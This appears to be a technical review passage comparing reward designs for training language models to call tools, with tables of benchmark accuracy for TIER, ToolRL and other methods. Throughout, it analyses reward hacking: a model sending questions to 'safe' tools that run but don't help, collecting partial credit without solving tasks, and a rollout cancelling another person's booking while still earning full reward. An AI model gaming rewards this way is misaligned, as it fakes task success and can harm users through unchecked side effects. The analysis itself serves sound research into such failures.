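A sequence of calls can earn partial credit without being close to the right one. If the model has a `get_time` function that needs no arguments, calling it earns 0.50 on every question. If the other three rollouts in the group choose the right function but give one argument the wrong type, their calls fail and they earn 0.375 each. GRPO then gives the useless call an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Rewarding `SELECT 1` for running on a database has the same weakness.

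Kulkarni and colleagues saw a model exploit the points for execution. When they removed the points for names, arguments and types but kept those for execution, the model sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, and answered incorrectly. Its accuracy on questions that need one call was 87.29%, compared with 94.38% for a model trained with neither kind of partial credit. They also report that giving the answer less weight let models collect the other points without solving the task.

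They say the checks on function definitions prevent this, but a safe call passes those checks too. The checks may help indirectly, by giving partial credit to calls that use the right function but contain a small mistake. Under the formula as printed, the safe call still gets a higher reward than the others in a group where every rollout fails.

TIER's reward also doesn't reflect anything that the final output doesn't show. If the expected output is a booking confirmation, a rollout that books the right table but also cancels somebody else's reservation can get full reward. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on trial calls that are safe, repeatable and use few resources, and they built 163 simulated tools to meet that condition.

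### The comparison with ToolRL

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards on DepthBench, their own set of tasks that need up to six tool calls. The tools in the test don't appear in training.

| Reward | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls | BFCL V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.54% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64.31% |
| None, with three examples in the prompt | 85.25% | 72.12% | 69.57% | 50.25% | – |
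| Format and answer only | 94.38% | 1.25% | 0% | 0% | 66.30% |
| ToolRL | 90.00% | 14.74% | 24.44% | 0% | 37.27% |
| TIER | 99.38% | 97.89% | 93.33% | 90.00% | 68.92% |

TIER's large lead on DepthBench doesn't depend on one training algorithm. Its overall accuracy was 98.57% in the main run, and 97.17% and 93.21% with two other variants of the algorithm.

It is less certain why ToolRL's reward fails. Kulkarni and colleagues write that it fails because it penalises valid alternatives, which become more common as tasks get longer. But a task with two calls, where the second needs the result of the first, leaves little room for alternatives, and ToolRL's reward was already 83 points behind on such tasks.

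The second row suggests another cause. Without examples, the untrained model never solved a task with several calls, but three examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to about 70% on tasks with two or four calls. It may mainly have lacked the notation for passing one call's output to the next. TIER gives credit for learning that notation, whereas the reward for format and answer almost never gives credit on such tasks. This doesn't explain why the model learned so little of the notation from ToolRL's partial credit.

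The ToolRL result on BFCL in the TIER comparison also looks unusual. The model's multi-turn score fell from 33.38% before training to 0.38% after. It correctly refrained from making a call on only 0.81% of BFCL questions with no suitable function, but handled 92.16% of such questions correctly on DepthBench. When Qu and colleagues trained the same base model with ToolRL's reward over whole rollouts, its average on BFCL's multi-turn and agentic tasks rose slightly, from 28.30 to 29.13. The collapse in the TIER comparison may therefore come from the training setup or output format as much as from the reward.

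Outside DepthBench, TIER's advantage over simpler rewards is modest. It beat the reward for format and answer by 2.62 points on BFCL. On NestFUL, a test of nested calls, training with TIER produced outputs that exactly matched the reference 68.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for ToolRL's reward.

### The methods side by side

For the tool-call reward model and TIER, the last column lists gaming that developers observed during training. The other entries in that column are based on the scoring rules or on single examples.

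| Method | Needs a reference | Accepts alternatives | Uses the earlier conversation | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-RL | Yes, calls or text | Partly, if they resemble the reference | Only through the reference | Near copies with a wrong detail |
| SWiRL's judge | No | Yes, if the judge approves | Yes | Plausible but unnecessary calls |
| Tool-call reward model | Final answer only | Yes, if the judge approves | Yes | Too few calls, under group-level advantages |
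| AST check | Yes, ideally with lists of values | Only listed ones | Only through the reference | Errors in arguments that the check leaves out |
| MatchTIR | Yes, every call and the answer | Partly, if they resemble the reference | Only through the reference | Repeated guesses, if unpaired calls cost nothing |
| TIER | Final output only | Yes | Only through the expected output | Safe calls that run but don't help |
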